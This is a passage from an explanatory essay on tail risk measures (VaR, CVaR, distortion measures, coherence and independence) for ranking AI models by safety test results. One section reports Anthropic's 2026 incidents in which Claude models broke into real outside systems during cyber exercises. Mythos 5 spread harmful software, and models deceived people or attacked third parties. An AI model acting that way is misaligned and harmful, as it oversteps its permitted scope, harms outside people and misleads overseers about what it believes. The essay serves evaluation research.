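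Raising the loss of Model B's rare failure from 150 to 250 brings B's average to 0.025, so Model A, at 0.02, comes out ahead without any tail measure. Anyone who prefers A can say that the rare failure is more than 200 times as bad as an ordinary one and defend that number in public. Looking at the worst 1% also implies a trade-off between rare and common harms, but nobody has to state it. If a loss of 250 already covers all the harm, extra weight on the tail counts part of it twice.

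The average also improves when terrible failures become rarer. A rule that a catastrophe must never happen treats it as an infinite loss, so making catastrophes rarer doesn't improve the score unless it eliminates them. The same is true when a model is judged by its single worst answer.

This reply answers most of the argument from irreversibility, but it needs a number for each harm, and people disagree about the numbers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human values don't define a single, stable target for AI systems, because they vary between people, conflict and change. Suppose three experts put the loss from B's failure at 50, 150 and 1,000. With the median, 150, B is the better model. With the mean, 400, B's average loss is 0.04, twice A's. The ranking therefore depends on how evaluators combine the experts' estimates. Tail measures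 that average the worst losses have the same problem, because they take those losses from the same disputed scale.

Very large severities cause another difficulty. Suppose someone suggests that Model A has a one-in-10-billion chance per prompt of starting a disaster with a loss of 10 billion. That alone adds 1 to A's average, fifty times as much as all the observed failures combined. If the real probability is ten times lower, it still adds 0.1, five times as much as those failures. No feasible test can tell these probabilities apart, so the comparison between A and B depends on a guess about one event. Averaging over the worst 1% makes this worse, because the same event then adds 100. Evaluators could cap the severities, but the cap would then determine the weight of the failures that worry people most.

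Weighting failures by severity helps least when a failure never appears in the sample, because its estimated contribution to the average is then zero, however severe it is. Evaluators can add a guess for failures they haven't seen, but then a speculative disaster can affect the result. A tail measure calculated from the same sample also misses the failure. Navaie points out that the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

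### Seven runs out of 481 million

Most of these problems appeared together in a series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026, during capture-the-flag exercises in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and several Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations.

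Anthropic disclosed the first cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had entered outside systems. The company judged these "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test) than to misalignment, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

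By September, Anthropic had found a seventh run and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The wider search found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, for which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

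| Runs counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests reviewed by July | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| All transcripts searched by September | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

The institute's test defined an incident differently, so its rate isn't strictly comparable. But between the two Anthropic searches, the average fell about 3,000-fold while the number of bad runs rose by one. The wider search added a huge number of runs that gave Claude little opportunity to do this kind of harm. Its first stage found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.

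Assigning higher severities would not have raised the average much. If each of the seven runs had a loss of a million, they would add about 0.015 to the average over all 481 million runs, which is less than Model A's average loss from its minor failures. Averaging over only the worst 1% of runs would still spread the seven losses over 4.8 million runs.

Anthropic studied the runs as evidence of what the models would do whenever a similar situation came up, rather than counting them. It withdrew its July interpretation and described two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

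Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It had put harmful software into a public repository, and 15 outside systems had installed the software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

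The reassuring case from July also looked worse. When researchers restarted the newest model at the point where it had backed off, it backed off again in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the original result was probably luck.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of them. The figures for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. These rates make more sense as one part of the expected loss from this kind of failure:

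$$P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{situation}) \times \text{severity}.$$

The exercise gives a rough estimate of the middle factor, but Anthropic doesn't know the first factor for real use. An average over past runs combines the two, and it applies only to the mix of runs the company happened to have.

The middle factor is uncertain too. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The models did severe harm only after saying that some part of the situation was fake, and in this exercise they were right. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation might be more careful elsewhere, although Mythos 5 had also called real surroundings simulated.

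The usual scores had given little warning before release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't proceed. It released the version without these tasks because staff found it more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment than the other, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and it scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution, so scoring the results by severity could not have revealed this failure.

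In September, Anthropic also wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how serious the consequences of these known kinds of misalignment could be. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had already raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic refers to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures. A few runs changed the company's assessment of the risk but hardly affected any average over its transcripts.

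Anthropic has added exercises like these to its pre-release tests, but averaging their results can again hide failures. In one experiment, researchers placed Opus 5 at decision points from the earlier incidents and sampled its next step. It held back every time at the point from Mythos 5's run, but almost never at the point from the internal research model's run.

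## How do measures of the worst cases work?

An average can hide the worst results, so an evaluator can instead average only those results or give them more weight than the rest. Most measures that do this come from finance, where a bank needs one number for how much it could lose. A bank's loss depends on the market, whereas the loss in an evaluation, $L = \ell(x,y)$, depends on the prompt $x$ and the sampled answer $y$. Each measure turns the probability distribution of $L$ into one number, and a lower number is better.

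### Value at risk

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss at the edge of the tail. For a tail fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it is the smallest number that at most a fraction $\lambda$ of the answers exceed:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_\lambda(L) = \min\{c : \Pr(L > c) \le \lambda\}.$$

Finance writers usually quote the level $1-\lambda$ instead. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives 90%, 95% and 99% as the common levels, which correspond to the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes.

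Model A has a loss of 1 on 2% of prompts, and Model B has a loss of 150 on 0.01%. At a tail fraction of 1%, A's VaR is 1, because more than 1% of its answers have that loss. B's VaR is 0, because 99.99% of its answers are harmless, and it would still be 0 if each failure had a loss of 150 million. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) count this insensitivity to very large losses beyond the threshold among VaR's serious deficiencies.

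VaR can also jump when the tail fraction changes only slightly. A looks harmless at a tail fraction of 2%, where its VaR is 0, but not at 1.99%, where its VaR is 1.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss within the tail. One way to write it is as an average of VaR over all the smaller tail fractions:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda(L) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^\lambda \operatorname{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

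As $u$ increases from 0 to $\lambda$, $\operatorname{VaR}_u$ goes through the losses in the tail from largest to smallest. To calculate CVaR on a test with 10,000 equally weighted answers and a tail fraction of 1%, the evaluator averages the 100 largest losses. International banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, in their 2016 rules for market risk.

CVaR has to be defined carefully when many outcomes have exactly the same loss, as is normal in a safety test, where most answers have a loss of 0. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions that agree when losses are spread smoothly and disagree otherwise. One common version averages all losses at or above VaR. For Model A at a tail fraction of 5%, VaR is 0 and every answer has a loss of at least 0, so this version gives 0.02, the average over all prompts.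 Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 1. The worst 5% consists of the 2% of answers that fail and another 3% that are harmless, so its true average is 0.4. The definition that Acerbi and Tasche recommend gives this value because it includes only as many of the answers with a loss equal to VaR as it needs to fill the tail. They also prove that CVaR defined this way changes continuously with the tail fraction, while VaR can jump.

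For the two models, the formula gives

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda(A) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{0.02}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda(B) = \min\!\left(150, \frac{0.015}{\lambda}\right).$$

| Tail fraction | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
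| 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 150 |

B has the lower CVaR when the tail fraction is above 1.5%, and A does when it is below. At 1%, VaR and CVaR rank the models in opposite orders.

At 5%, the CVaRs are the two averages multiplied by 20. All the failures of both models fit inside the worst 5% of answers, and the rest of that tail is zeros. The evaluator therefore divides the same total loss by 5% of the answers instead of all of them. Any model whose failures all fit inside the tail has its average multiplied by the same factor, $1/\lambda$, so CVaR ranks these models in the same order as average loss does.

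CVaR can differ from a rescaled average only if the tail fraction $\lambda$ is smaller than some model's failure rate. When $\lambda$ is below 2%, A's failures fill the whole tail, so its CVaR stays at 1. B's CVaR is $0.015/\lambda$, which keeps rising as $\lambda$ shrinks and reaches 1 at $\lambda = 1.5\%$. Real failure rates can be low enough to make this condition a practical problem. The six kinds of misbehaviour listed earlier for GPT-5.4 affected at most 0.72% of its answers in real use. If those were the model's only failures, its CVaR at 1% would be exactly 100 times its average loss, whatever severity scale OpenAI chose.

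### Finding the tail without sorting

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is another formula for CVaR:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a threshold that the evaluator can choose. The first term of the formula is $c$ itself, and the second is the expected excess above $c$ divided by the tail fraction $\lambda$. Raising $c$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by $\Pr(L>c)/\lambda$ times as much. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction $\lambda$ of the answers lie above $c$, so the threshold that minimizes the total is VaR.

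We can use the worst 1% as the example again. For Model A, 2% of answers lie above any threshold below 1, so raising $c$ toward 1 lowers the second term by twice as much as it raises the first. The best threshold is 1, and the total is $1 + 0 = 1$. For Model B, only 0.01% of answers lie above 0, so raising the threshold adds more to the first term than it removes from the second. The best threshold is 0, and the total is $0.015/0.01 = 1.5$.

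With a sample of $n$ graded answers, the evaluator replaces the expectation with a sum:

$$c + \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i - c,\,0).$$

The minimum is CVaR, and the threshold $c$ that achieves it is VaR. For a fixed $c$, the formula is an ordinary average of a modified loss, so developers can also use it to train on CVaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of American stocks and government bonds. They also proved that if losses follow a normal distribution, minimising CVaR, VaR or variance gives the same portfolio for a given minimum average return. This holds as long as the return requirement is binding and the tail fraction is at most 50%. The choice of measure matters much more for a language model, whose losses are nearly all zero with a few large exceptions.

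### An opponent with limited power

CVaR also has a *dual* form, which describes the same number as the result of a contest:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda(L) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[w L] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w \le \frac{1}{\lambda}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1.$$

Imagine an opponent who wants the model's average loss to be as high as possible and can change how often each prompt occurs. The weight $w$ is the factor by which the opponent multiplies a prompt's frequency. The opponent can make any prompt rarer, or remove it, but can't make any prompt more than $1/\lambda$ times as common. The frequencies must still add up to 100%. CVaR is the highest average loss the opponent can reach. (This assumes, as with A and B, that a model always answers a prompt the same way. Otherwise the opponent must also be able to reweight the different answers to one prompt.)

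At a tail fraction of 1%, the opponent can increase a prompt's weight by at most a factor of 100. Against Model B, the opponent raises the failing prompts from 0.01% of the total to 1%, and the average loss becomes $0.01 \times 150 = 1.5$. Against Model A, the opponent needs only a factor of 50 to raise the failing prompts to 100% of the total. The average loss is then 1, and a larger factor can't increase it.

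A developer can therefore choose the tail fraction based on how much use might change after release. If no prompt's share of use more than triples, the average loss in future use can't exceed the CVaR at a tail fraction of one third, which is 0.06 for A and 0.045 for B. A smaller tail fraction protects against larger changes in use. The developer needs a limit on how much any prompt's share will grow, but doesn't have to predict which prompts will become common.

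Real attackers don't face such a limit. At a tail fraction of 1%, CVaR's opponent can raise the frequency of a prompt from one in a billion requests to one in 10 million, but it can't add a prompt that never occurs. An attacker who knows the prompt can send it at will. CVaR over ordinary use is therefore better suited to shifts in what people ask than to deliberate attacks.

### Choosing the weights for every rank

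CVaR gives the same weight to every outcome in the tail and none to the others, so an outcome just outside the tail doesn't count at all. A *spectral risk measure* lets the weight fall gradually instead:

$$\rho_\varphi(L) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\operatorname{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

Here $u$ is an outcome's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $\varphi(u)$ is the weight at that rank. The weights must be nonnegative, average 1, and never increase as outcomes improve. If $\varphi(u) = 1$ everywhere, the result is the plain average. For CVaR, $\varphi(u)$ is $1/\lambda$ for the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes and 0 for the rest.

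A *distortion risk measure* achieves the same thing by changing probabilities. For a loss that is never negative, the ordinary average equals the area under the curve of $\Pr(L > t)$, the chance that the loss exceeds $t$. A distortion measure first passes each of these probabilities through a function $g$ that never decreases, with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$:

$$\rho_g(L) = \int_0^\infty g\big(\Pr(L > t)\big)\,dt.$$

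If $g(q) = q$, this is the average again. If $g$ is concave, meaning it rises fastest at the smallest probabilities, this is a spectral measure whose weights are the slopes of $g$. A jump in $g$ at zero puts extra weight on the worst outcome. Föllmer and Weber show that every spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions. VaR is a distortion measure too, but its $g$ isn't concave because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the tail.

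If a model's loss is $s$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to $s\,g(p)$. This gives $g(0.02)$ for Model A and $150\,g(0.0001)$ for Model B. The two models are equally bad when the loss from one of B's failures is $g(0.02)/g(0.0001)$, which is the break-even loss in the last column.

| Measure | $g(q)$ for $q > 0$ | A | B | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $q$ | 0.020 | 0.015 | 200 |
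| CVaR, worst 5% | $\min(20q, 1)$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 200 |
| Expected worst of 32 answers | $1-(1-q)^{32}$ | 0.476 | 0.479 | 149 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $\min(100q, 1)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Average plus 0.1% attackers | $0.999q + 0.001$ | 0.021 | 0.165 | 19 |
| Square root | $\sqrt{q}$ | 0.141 | 1.5 | 14 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 0 up to 0.01, then 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

The fifth row is the earlier example in which one request in a thousand comes from someone who knows the model's worst prompts. The result is 99.9% of the average plus 0.1% of the maximum, which is a spectral measure. An evaluator can therefore describe it either as an average over a prompt distribution that includes attackers' prompts or as extra weight on the worst case.

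The break-even loss makes the trade-off behind each measure explicit. B fails on one prompt in 10,000, and A fails on one in 50. Someone who uses the worst 1% accepts that B's failures are as bad overall as A's once each of B's failures has a loss of 100. Someone who averages accepts a break-even loss of 200. The choice between these numbers can't be settled mathematically, but people can at least argue about them directly.

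### What coherence means without a portfolio

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. A measure with all four is *coherent*. For two losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ that depend on the same random event, a coherent measure $\rho$ satisfies:

- monotonicity: if $L_1 \le L_2$ in every case, then $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$;
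- translation invariance: $\rho(L + a) = \rho(L) + a$ for any constant $a$;
- positive homogeneity: $\rho(hL) = h\,\rho(L)$ for any $h > 0$;
- subadditivity: $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$.

In finance, $\rho$ is the amount of capital a bank must hold to make its position acceptable. An evaluator has no capital or portfolio, so each property of $\rho$ needs a new justification.

Monotonicity is the easiest to defend. A model whose answers are at least as good as another's on every prompt shouldn't get a worse score. Some natural measures violate this. Suppose an evaluator adds twice the standard deviation to the average loss to penalise unpredictable models. A model that always has a loss of 1 scores 1. A model with a loss of 1 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest gets a worse score, $0.8 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, although it is better on 20% of prompts and equal on the others.

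Translation invariance loses most of its original purpose in alignment evaluation. In finance, it means that a bank that adds a million dollars in cash to a position needs a million less in reserve, but a developer has nothing like cash to offset a harmful answer. The property still ensures that if a grader adds 0.1 to every loss, every model's score rises by 0.1 and the ranking stays the same.

Positive homogeneity means that the units of the severity scale don't affect which model ranks better. The *entropic risk measure*, $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, which gives large losses exponentially more weight, lacks this property. With $\gamma = 0.001$, it is about 0.020 for Model A and 0.016 for Model B, so B is better. If the evaluator multiplies all the losses by ten and keeps $\gamma$ the same, it is about 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, so A is better. Föllmer and Weber consider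 homogeneity questionable in finance, because it makes any acceptable position acceptable at a million times the size. That objection matters less for a severity scale, where multiplying the losses usually only changes the units.

In finance, subadditivity means that combining two positions doesn't create extra risk. The same property is useful when an evaluator measures two kinds of harm. If one team scores a model's answers for dangerous medical advice and another scores the same answers for leaking private data, the sum of their scores is an upper limit on the score for both harms together, so the teams can work separately without underestimating the total.

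VaR gives no such limit. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice on 0.8% of prompts and leaks data on a different 0.8%, with a loss of 1 each time. At a tail fraction of 1%, a team measuring either harm alone would report a VaR of 0, because each occurs on less than 1% of prompts. But the model does one or the other on 1.6% of prompts, so the VaR for both together is 1. CVaR is 0.8 for each harm and 1 for both, which is below the sum of 1.6. Föllmer and Weber use two such events, each too rare to affect VaR on its own, to prove that VaR isn't subadditive in general.

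Not everyone in finance accepts subadditivity. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues argue in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* that it can allow the risk of a shortfall to grow when two companies merge. They propose an additional condition for regulators, which VaR meets at a suitable level. Their objection concerns how much capital a merged company must hold, so it has no direct counterpart in an evaluation. Subadditivity concerns the sum of two losses on the same prompt, so it doesn't cover what happens when an evaluator pools prompts from two groups of users.

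*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) argues for a list of axioms for robotics, outside finance, and the measures that satisfy them are the distortion measures that are also coherent. Föllmer and Weber report a theorem that coherent measures belong to this class if they have two further properties. First, the score must depend only on how likely each loss is, not on which prompts cause it. Second, if two kinds of harm always rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, the score for their total must equal the sum of their separate scores, because neither can offset the other.

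Coherence doesn't favour CVaR over the plain average, because the average is also coherent. It satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, homogeneity and subadditivity (with equality). The maximum is coherent too. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For the plain average, that set contains only the actual distribution. Föllmer and Weber add that any other coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses gives a higher number than the average whenever the loss varies at all. Coherence is therefore a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but an evaluator who wants to replace the average with CVaR needs a different argument. That argument must also justify giving up independence and elicitability, two properties that the average has and CVaR lacks.

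### Why pass/fail tests cannot reverse the ranking

Suppose now that the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and that a fraction $p$ of the answers fail. The opponent in the dual form can multiply the share of failures by at most $1/\lambda$, and can't raise it above 100%. So

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda(L) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{\lambda}\right).$$

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), a paper on training classifiers, proves the formula. If two models fail on 0.2% and 0.5% of answers, their CVaRs at a tail fraction of 1% are 0.2 and 0.5. If they fail on 2% and 5%, both CVaRs are 1, and the evaluator can't tell from them which model is better. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that in training, when every available model's failure rate exceeds the tail fraction, all of them count as optimal by CVaR.

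The same limitation applies to every distortion measure. The chance that a pass/fail loss exceeds $t$ is $p$ for any $t$ from 0 up to 1, and zero from 1 onwards. Hence

$$\rho_g(L) = \int_0^1 g(p)\,dt = g(p).$$

Because $g$ never decreases, a model with a lower failure rate never gets a worse score. If $g$ rises everywhere, the score ranks models exactly by failure rate. If $g$ is flat somewhere, as it is for VaR and CVaR, models with different failure rates can tie.

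Limiting the opponent in a different way doesn't help either. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) considers opponents who face a limit on how far the new distribution as a whole can move from the old one, rather than a limit on each weight. With pass/fail losses, the highest error rate such an opponent can cause again increases with the ordinary error rate, because all failures have the same loss and only their number matters.

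Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass/fail grades. Replacing such a benchmark's average with the CVaR of the same grades would keep the models in the same order, possibly with more ties. For example, on a pass/fail scale, Model A's CVaR is higher than Model B's when the tail fraction is above 0.01%, and both are 1 when it is 0.01% or lower.

To change the order, the evaluator has to grade how bad the failures are, or combine answers before looking at the tail. For example, if a model fails on half of its tries at one prompt, its average loss on that prompt is 0.5. The proof then doesn't apply, because the losses are no longer all 0 or 1.

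## Which axioms does weighting the worst cases give up?

An evaluator who replaces the average with CVaR gives up several of the average's properties. Adding harmless prompts to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. Scores for separate groups of users no longer determine the score for everyone, and one model can score worse than another in every group but better overall. There is also no proper way to score a forecast of CVaR on its own. Some decision theorists think a rational person can give up these properties, and economists have proposed other axioms that CVaR satisfies.

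### Padding a test with harmless prompts

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, for consistent choices between gambles. The most disputed one is *independence*. Take two gambles $X$ and $Y$, any third gamble $Z$, and a probability $p$ greater than 0. Then

$$X \succeq Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pX + (1-p)Z \;\succeq\; pY + (1-p)Z.$$

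The sign $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as", and $pX + (1-p)Z$ is a mixture that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. Both sides contain $Z$ with the same probability, so $Z$ shouldn't affect the choice. Anyone who satisfies independence and a few less controversial axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of some number they attach to each outcome.

In an evaluation, the gamble is the loss on a random prompt, and a mixture is a pool of two sets of prompts. The average satisfies independence because the average loss on a pool is a weighted average of the two sets' average losses.

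CVaR violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options in the same proportion with a third shouldn't change which of the two is better. Suppose CVaR is the average loss on the worst 10% of prompts. A steady model with a loss of 5 on every prompt scores 5. A patchy model with a loss of 6 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest scores 6, so the steady model is better. Suppose each model's results are then pooled half and half with results on the same harmless prompts, where both models have a loss of 0. The steady model still scores 5, because it has a loss of 5 on half of the pool. The patchy model now has a loss of 6 on only 5% of the pool, so half of its worst 10% is zeros and its score falls to 3, which makes it the better model.

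| | Steady model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average, original prompts | 5 | 0.6 |
| CVaR, original prompts | 5 | 6 |
| Average, half harmless prompts | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| CVaR, half harmless prompts | 5 | 3 |

The ranking by CVaR reverses once harmless prompts make up more than a sixth of the pool, but the ranking by average stays the same however many there are.

This matters for hand-built benchmarks, because their makers decide how many easy prompts to include. OpenAI's main safety benchmarks leave them out, but another developer might keep them to check that nothing has broken. If two models do equally well on the easy prompts, that decision shouldn't determine which model ranks higher. In a random sample of real use, the share of easy prompts depends on what users send, so the worst 10% has a clearer meaning. But if a product attracts many new users who only say hello, that share rises,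 and the ranking of two models can reverse even though neither has changed and both answer the greetings equally well.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing the number of prompts in the tail instead of the fraction. Doubling the test with harmless prompts then halves the tail fraction to 5%, and the scores go back to 5 and 6. Adding other prompts on which both models have the same loss can still reverse their order. Suppose an evaluator adds up each model's two largest losses. A model with losses of 5 and 5 totals 10, and a model with losses of 6 and 0 totals 6. If both models also have a loss of 7 on a new prompt, the totals become 12 and 13.

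Someone who prefers the steady model can keep independence, but only by changing the severity scale. They would have to count a loss of 6 as more than ten times as bad as a loss of 5. The average on the new scale would then favour the steady model with or without padding.

The entropic measure ranks models by the average of $e^{\gamma L}$, so it is an ordinary average on a steeper scale. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, study a family of measures that includes the entropic measure, CVaR and the average. Each adds a threshold to an expected penalty on the loss relative to that threshold, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Among the members that satisfy monotonicity, only the average and the entropic measure satisfy independence for half-and-half pools. But the entropic measure's rankings can depend on the units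 of the severity scale, so the average is the only measure in this family that gives an evaluator monotonicity, independence and rankings that don't depend on the units.

### Groups F and G

Evaluators often report results by language, age group or type of task. Knowing the size of each group is enough to combine the groups' averages into an overall average, but not to combine their CVaRs into an overall CVaR.

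Suppose a model serves two groups of users equally often. In group F, it has a loss of 10 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest. In group G, it has a loss of 5 on every prompt. At a tail fraction of 10%, its CVaR is 5 in each group. In the pool, 2.5% of prompts have a loss of 10 and half have a loss of 5, so the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.025 \times 10 + 0.075 \times 5}{0.10} = 6.25.$$

A rival model with a loss of 5.5 on every prompt in both groups would have a CVaR of 5.5 in F, in G and in the pool. By CVaR, the rival is therefore worse than the current model in each group but better in the pool. By average loss, the current model is better in F (0.5 against 5.5), in G (5 against 5.5) and in the pool (2.75 against 5.5).

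The opponent from CVaR's dual form helps explain the jump to 6.25, because pooling lets it move weight from one group to the other. At a tail fraction of 10%, the opponent can make any prompt up to ten times as common. In group F alone, this raises the failing prompts' share of the weight from 5% to 50%, and the other half has to stay on harmless prompts. In the pool, it raises the share of F's failing prompts from 2.5% to 25%, and the opponent can put the remaining 75% on group G.

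The worst 10% of the pool consists of the worst 5% of F and the worst 15% of G. To calculate the overall score, an outsider would need F's score at 5% and G's at 15%, but the published scores are both at 10%. A developer who publishes CVaR by group should therefore also publish each group's full distribution of losses.

Blier-Wong and colleagues note that a pool's CVaR is never below the average of its parts' scores. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. When each group is scored separately, it gets the threshold that minimises its own score, which is 0 for F and 5 for G, but the pool must use one threshold for all groups. If the same threshold is best for every group, the scores combine just as averages do. This happens when failures in every group are rarer than the tail fraction, since the best threshold is then 0 for all of them. But CVaR is then just the average multiplied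 by a constant, so it adds nothing to the average.

*Betweenness* requires any mixture of two equally good gambles to be just as good as either one. It is weaker than independence, and groups F and G show that CVaR violates it. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), a philosophy paper, calls betweenness a compelling constraint on rational choice, though it argues that expected utility theory forbids reasonable attitudes to risk.

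A defender of CVaR can reply that the overall tail differs from the tail within a group. A country's median income doesn't follow from the medians of its regions either, and people don't consider medians incoherent for that reason. This is a fair answer to the jump from 5 to 6.25. It is less convincing about the rival, because an evaluator who chooses the rival can't name a group for which it does better by the evaluator's own measure. Anyone who publishes results by group, or lets different teams choose models for different users, has good reason to want a measure that rules out such a choice.

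### Learning which group the user is in

With the same numbers, a developer can predictably change its mind. Suppose it must choose between the current model and the rival before it knows whether a user belongs to F or G. The CVaR is 6.25 for the current model and 5.5 for the rival, so it chooses the rival. Then it learns that the user is in F, where the current model scores 5 and the rival 5.5, and it wants the current model instead. It would also have wanted the current model if the user had been in G, so it knows in advance that it will regret its choice. This violates *time consistency*, which requires that if one option is sure to look better later, it should look better now.

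The inconsistency can leave the company worse off. Suppose switching back causes a delay that adds 0.4 to the loss on every prompt. The company would still switch back, because 5.4 is less than 5.5. It would end up with the current model and the extra loss, when it could have chosen the current model from the start and avoided that loss.

Philosophers usually tell this story with a bookie who charges for each change of mind. Briggs (2015) discusses two versions in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, a 2013 book by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In one, people pay the bookie to switch after they learn something. In the other, they foresee that they will switch if they learn it, so they pay to stay ignorant. Our company, judging by the pool, would accept up to 0.75 of extra loss on every prompt to avoid learning the user's group.

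Buchak replies that the two versions assume different kinds of choosers. Only a naive chooser, who never thinks ahead, pays to switch. A sophisticated chooser predicts the later switch and takes it into account. They may pay to stay ignorant, but Buchak says the better sequence of choices was never really available to them. A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, so a bookie can't exploit them.

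A developer can be resolute by fixing the population, the tail fraction and the release rule in advance and refusing to reopen the decision group by group. This avoids the losses that repeated changes would cause, and it is sensible with any measure. But the developer would have to keep giving both groups the rival model even though, by its own scores, each group would be better off with the current one.

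Another solution is to take the CVaR within each group and then the CVaR of the group scores. The current model gets 5 and the rival 5.5, so the current model wins, in agreement with the groups. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides up the prompts. If F's failing prompts form their own group, the current model's score returns to 6.25 and the rival wins. An evaluator who makes one decision for everyone doesn't need time consistency, but one who expects to decide again as more information arrives has a strong reason to want it.

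### Checking a published forecast

Suppose a developer publishes a forecast before release, and outsiders later grade some of the model's answers. To score the forecast, they need a *scoring function*, a rule that penalizes a forecast based on what happened. A statistic is elicitable if, under some scoring function, forecasting its true value gives a lower expected penalty than forecasting any other number. Squared error does this for the average. For a quantile such as VaR, the penalty has to grow at different rates for forecasts that are too high and too low.

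The wrong scoring function can reward bad forecasts. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated the price of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true expected value every day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. By squared error, the statistician did best by a wide margin. By absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, with 0.96 against 0.97 (lower is better). By relative error, the optimist did best, with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97.

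Safety data are even more lopsided. Model B's average loss of 0.015 comes entirely from one prompt in 10,000. Suppose outsiders score the developer's forecast of that average by its absolute error against the loss on individual answers. The true value then has an expected penalty of about 0.03, while a forecast of zero has one of 0.015, so the developer scores better by claiming that the model is harmless. Squared error favours the true value, but the expected penalties are 2.249775 and 2.25, so outsiders would need a huge number of answers to see the difference.

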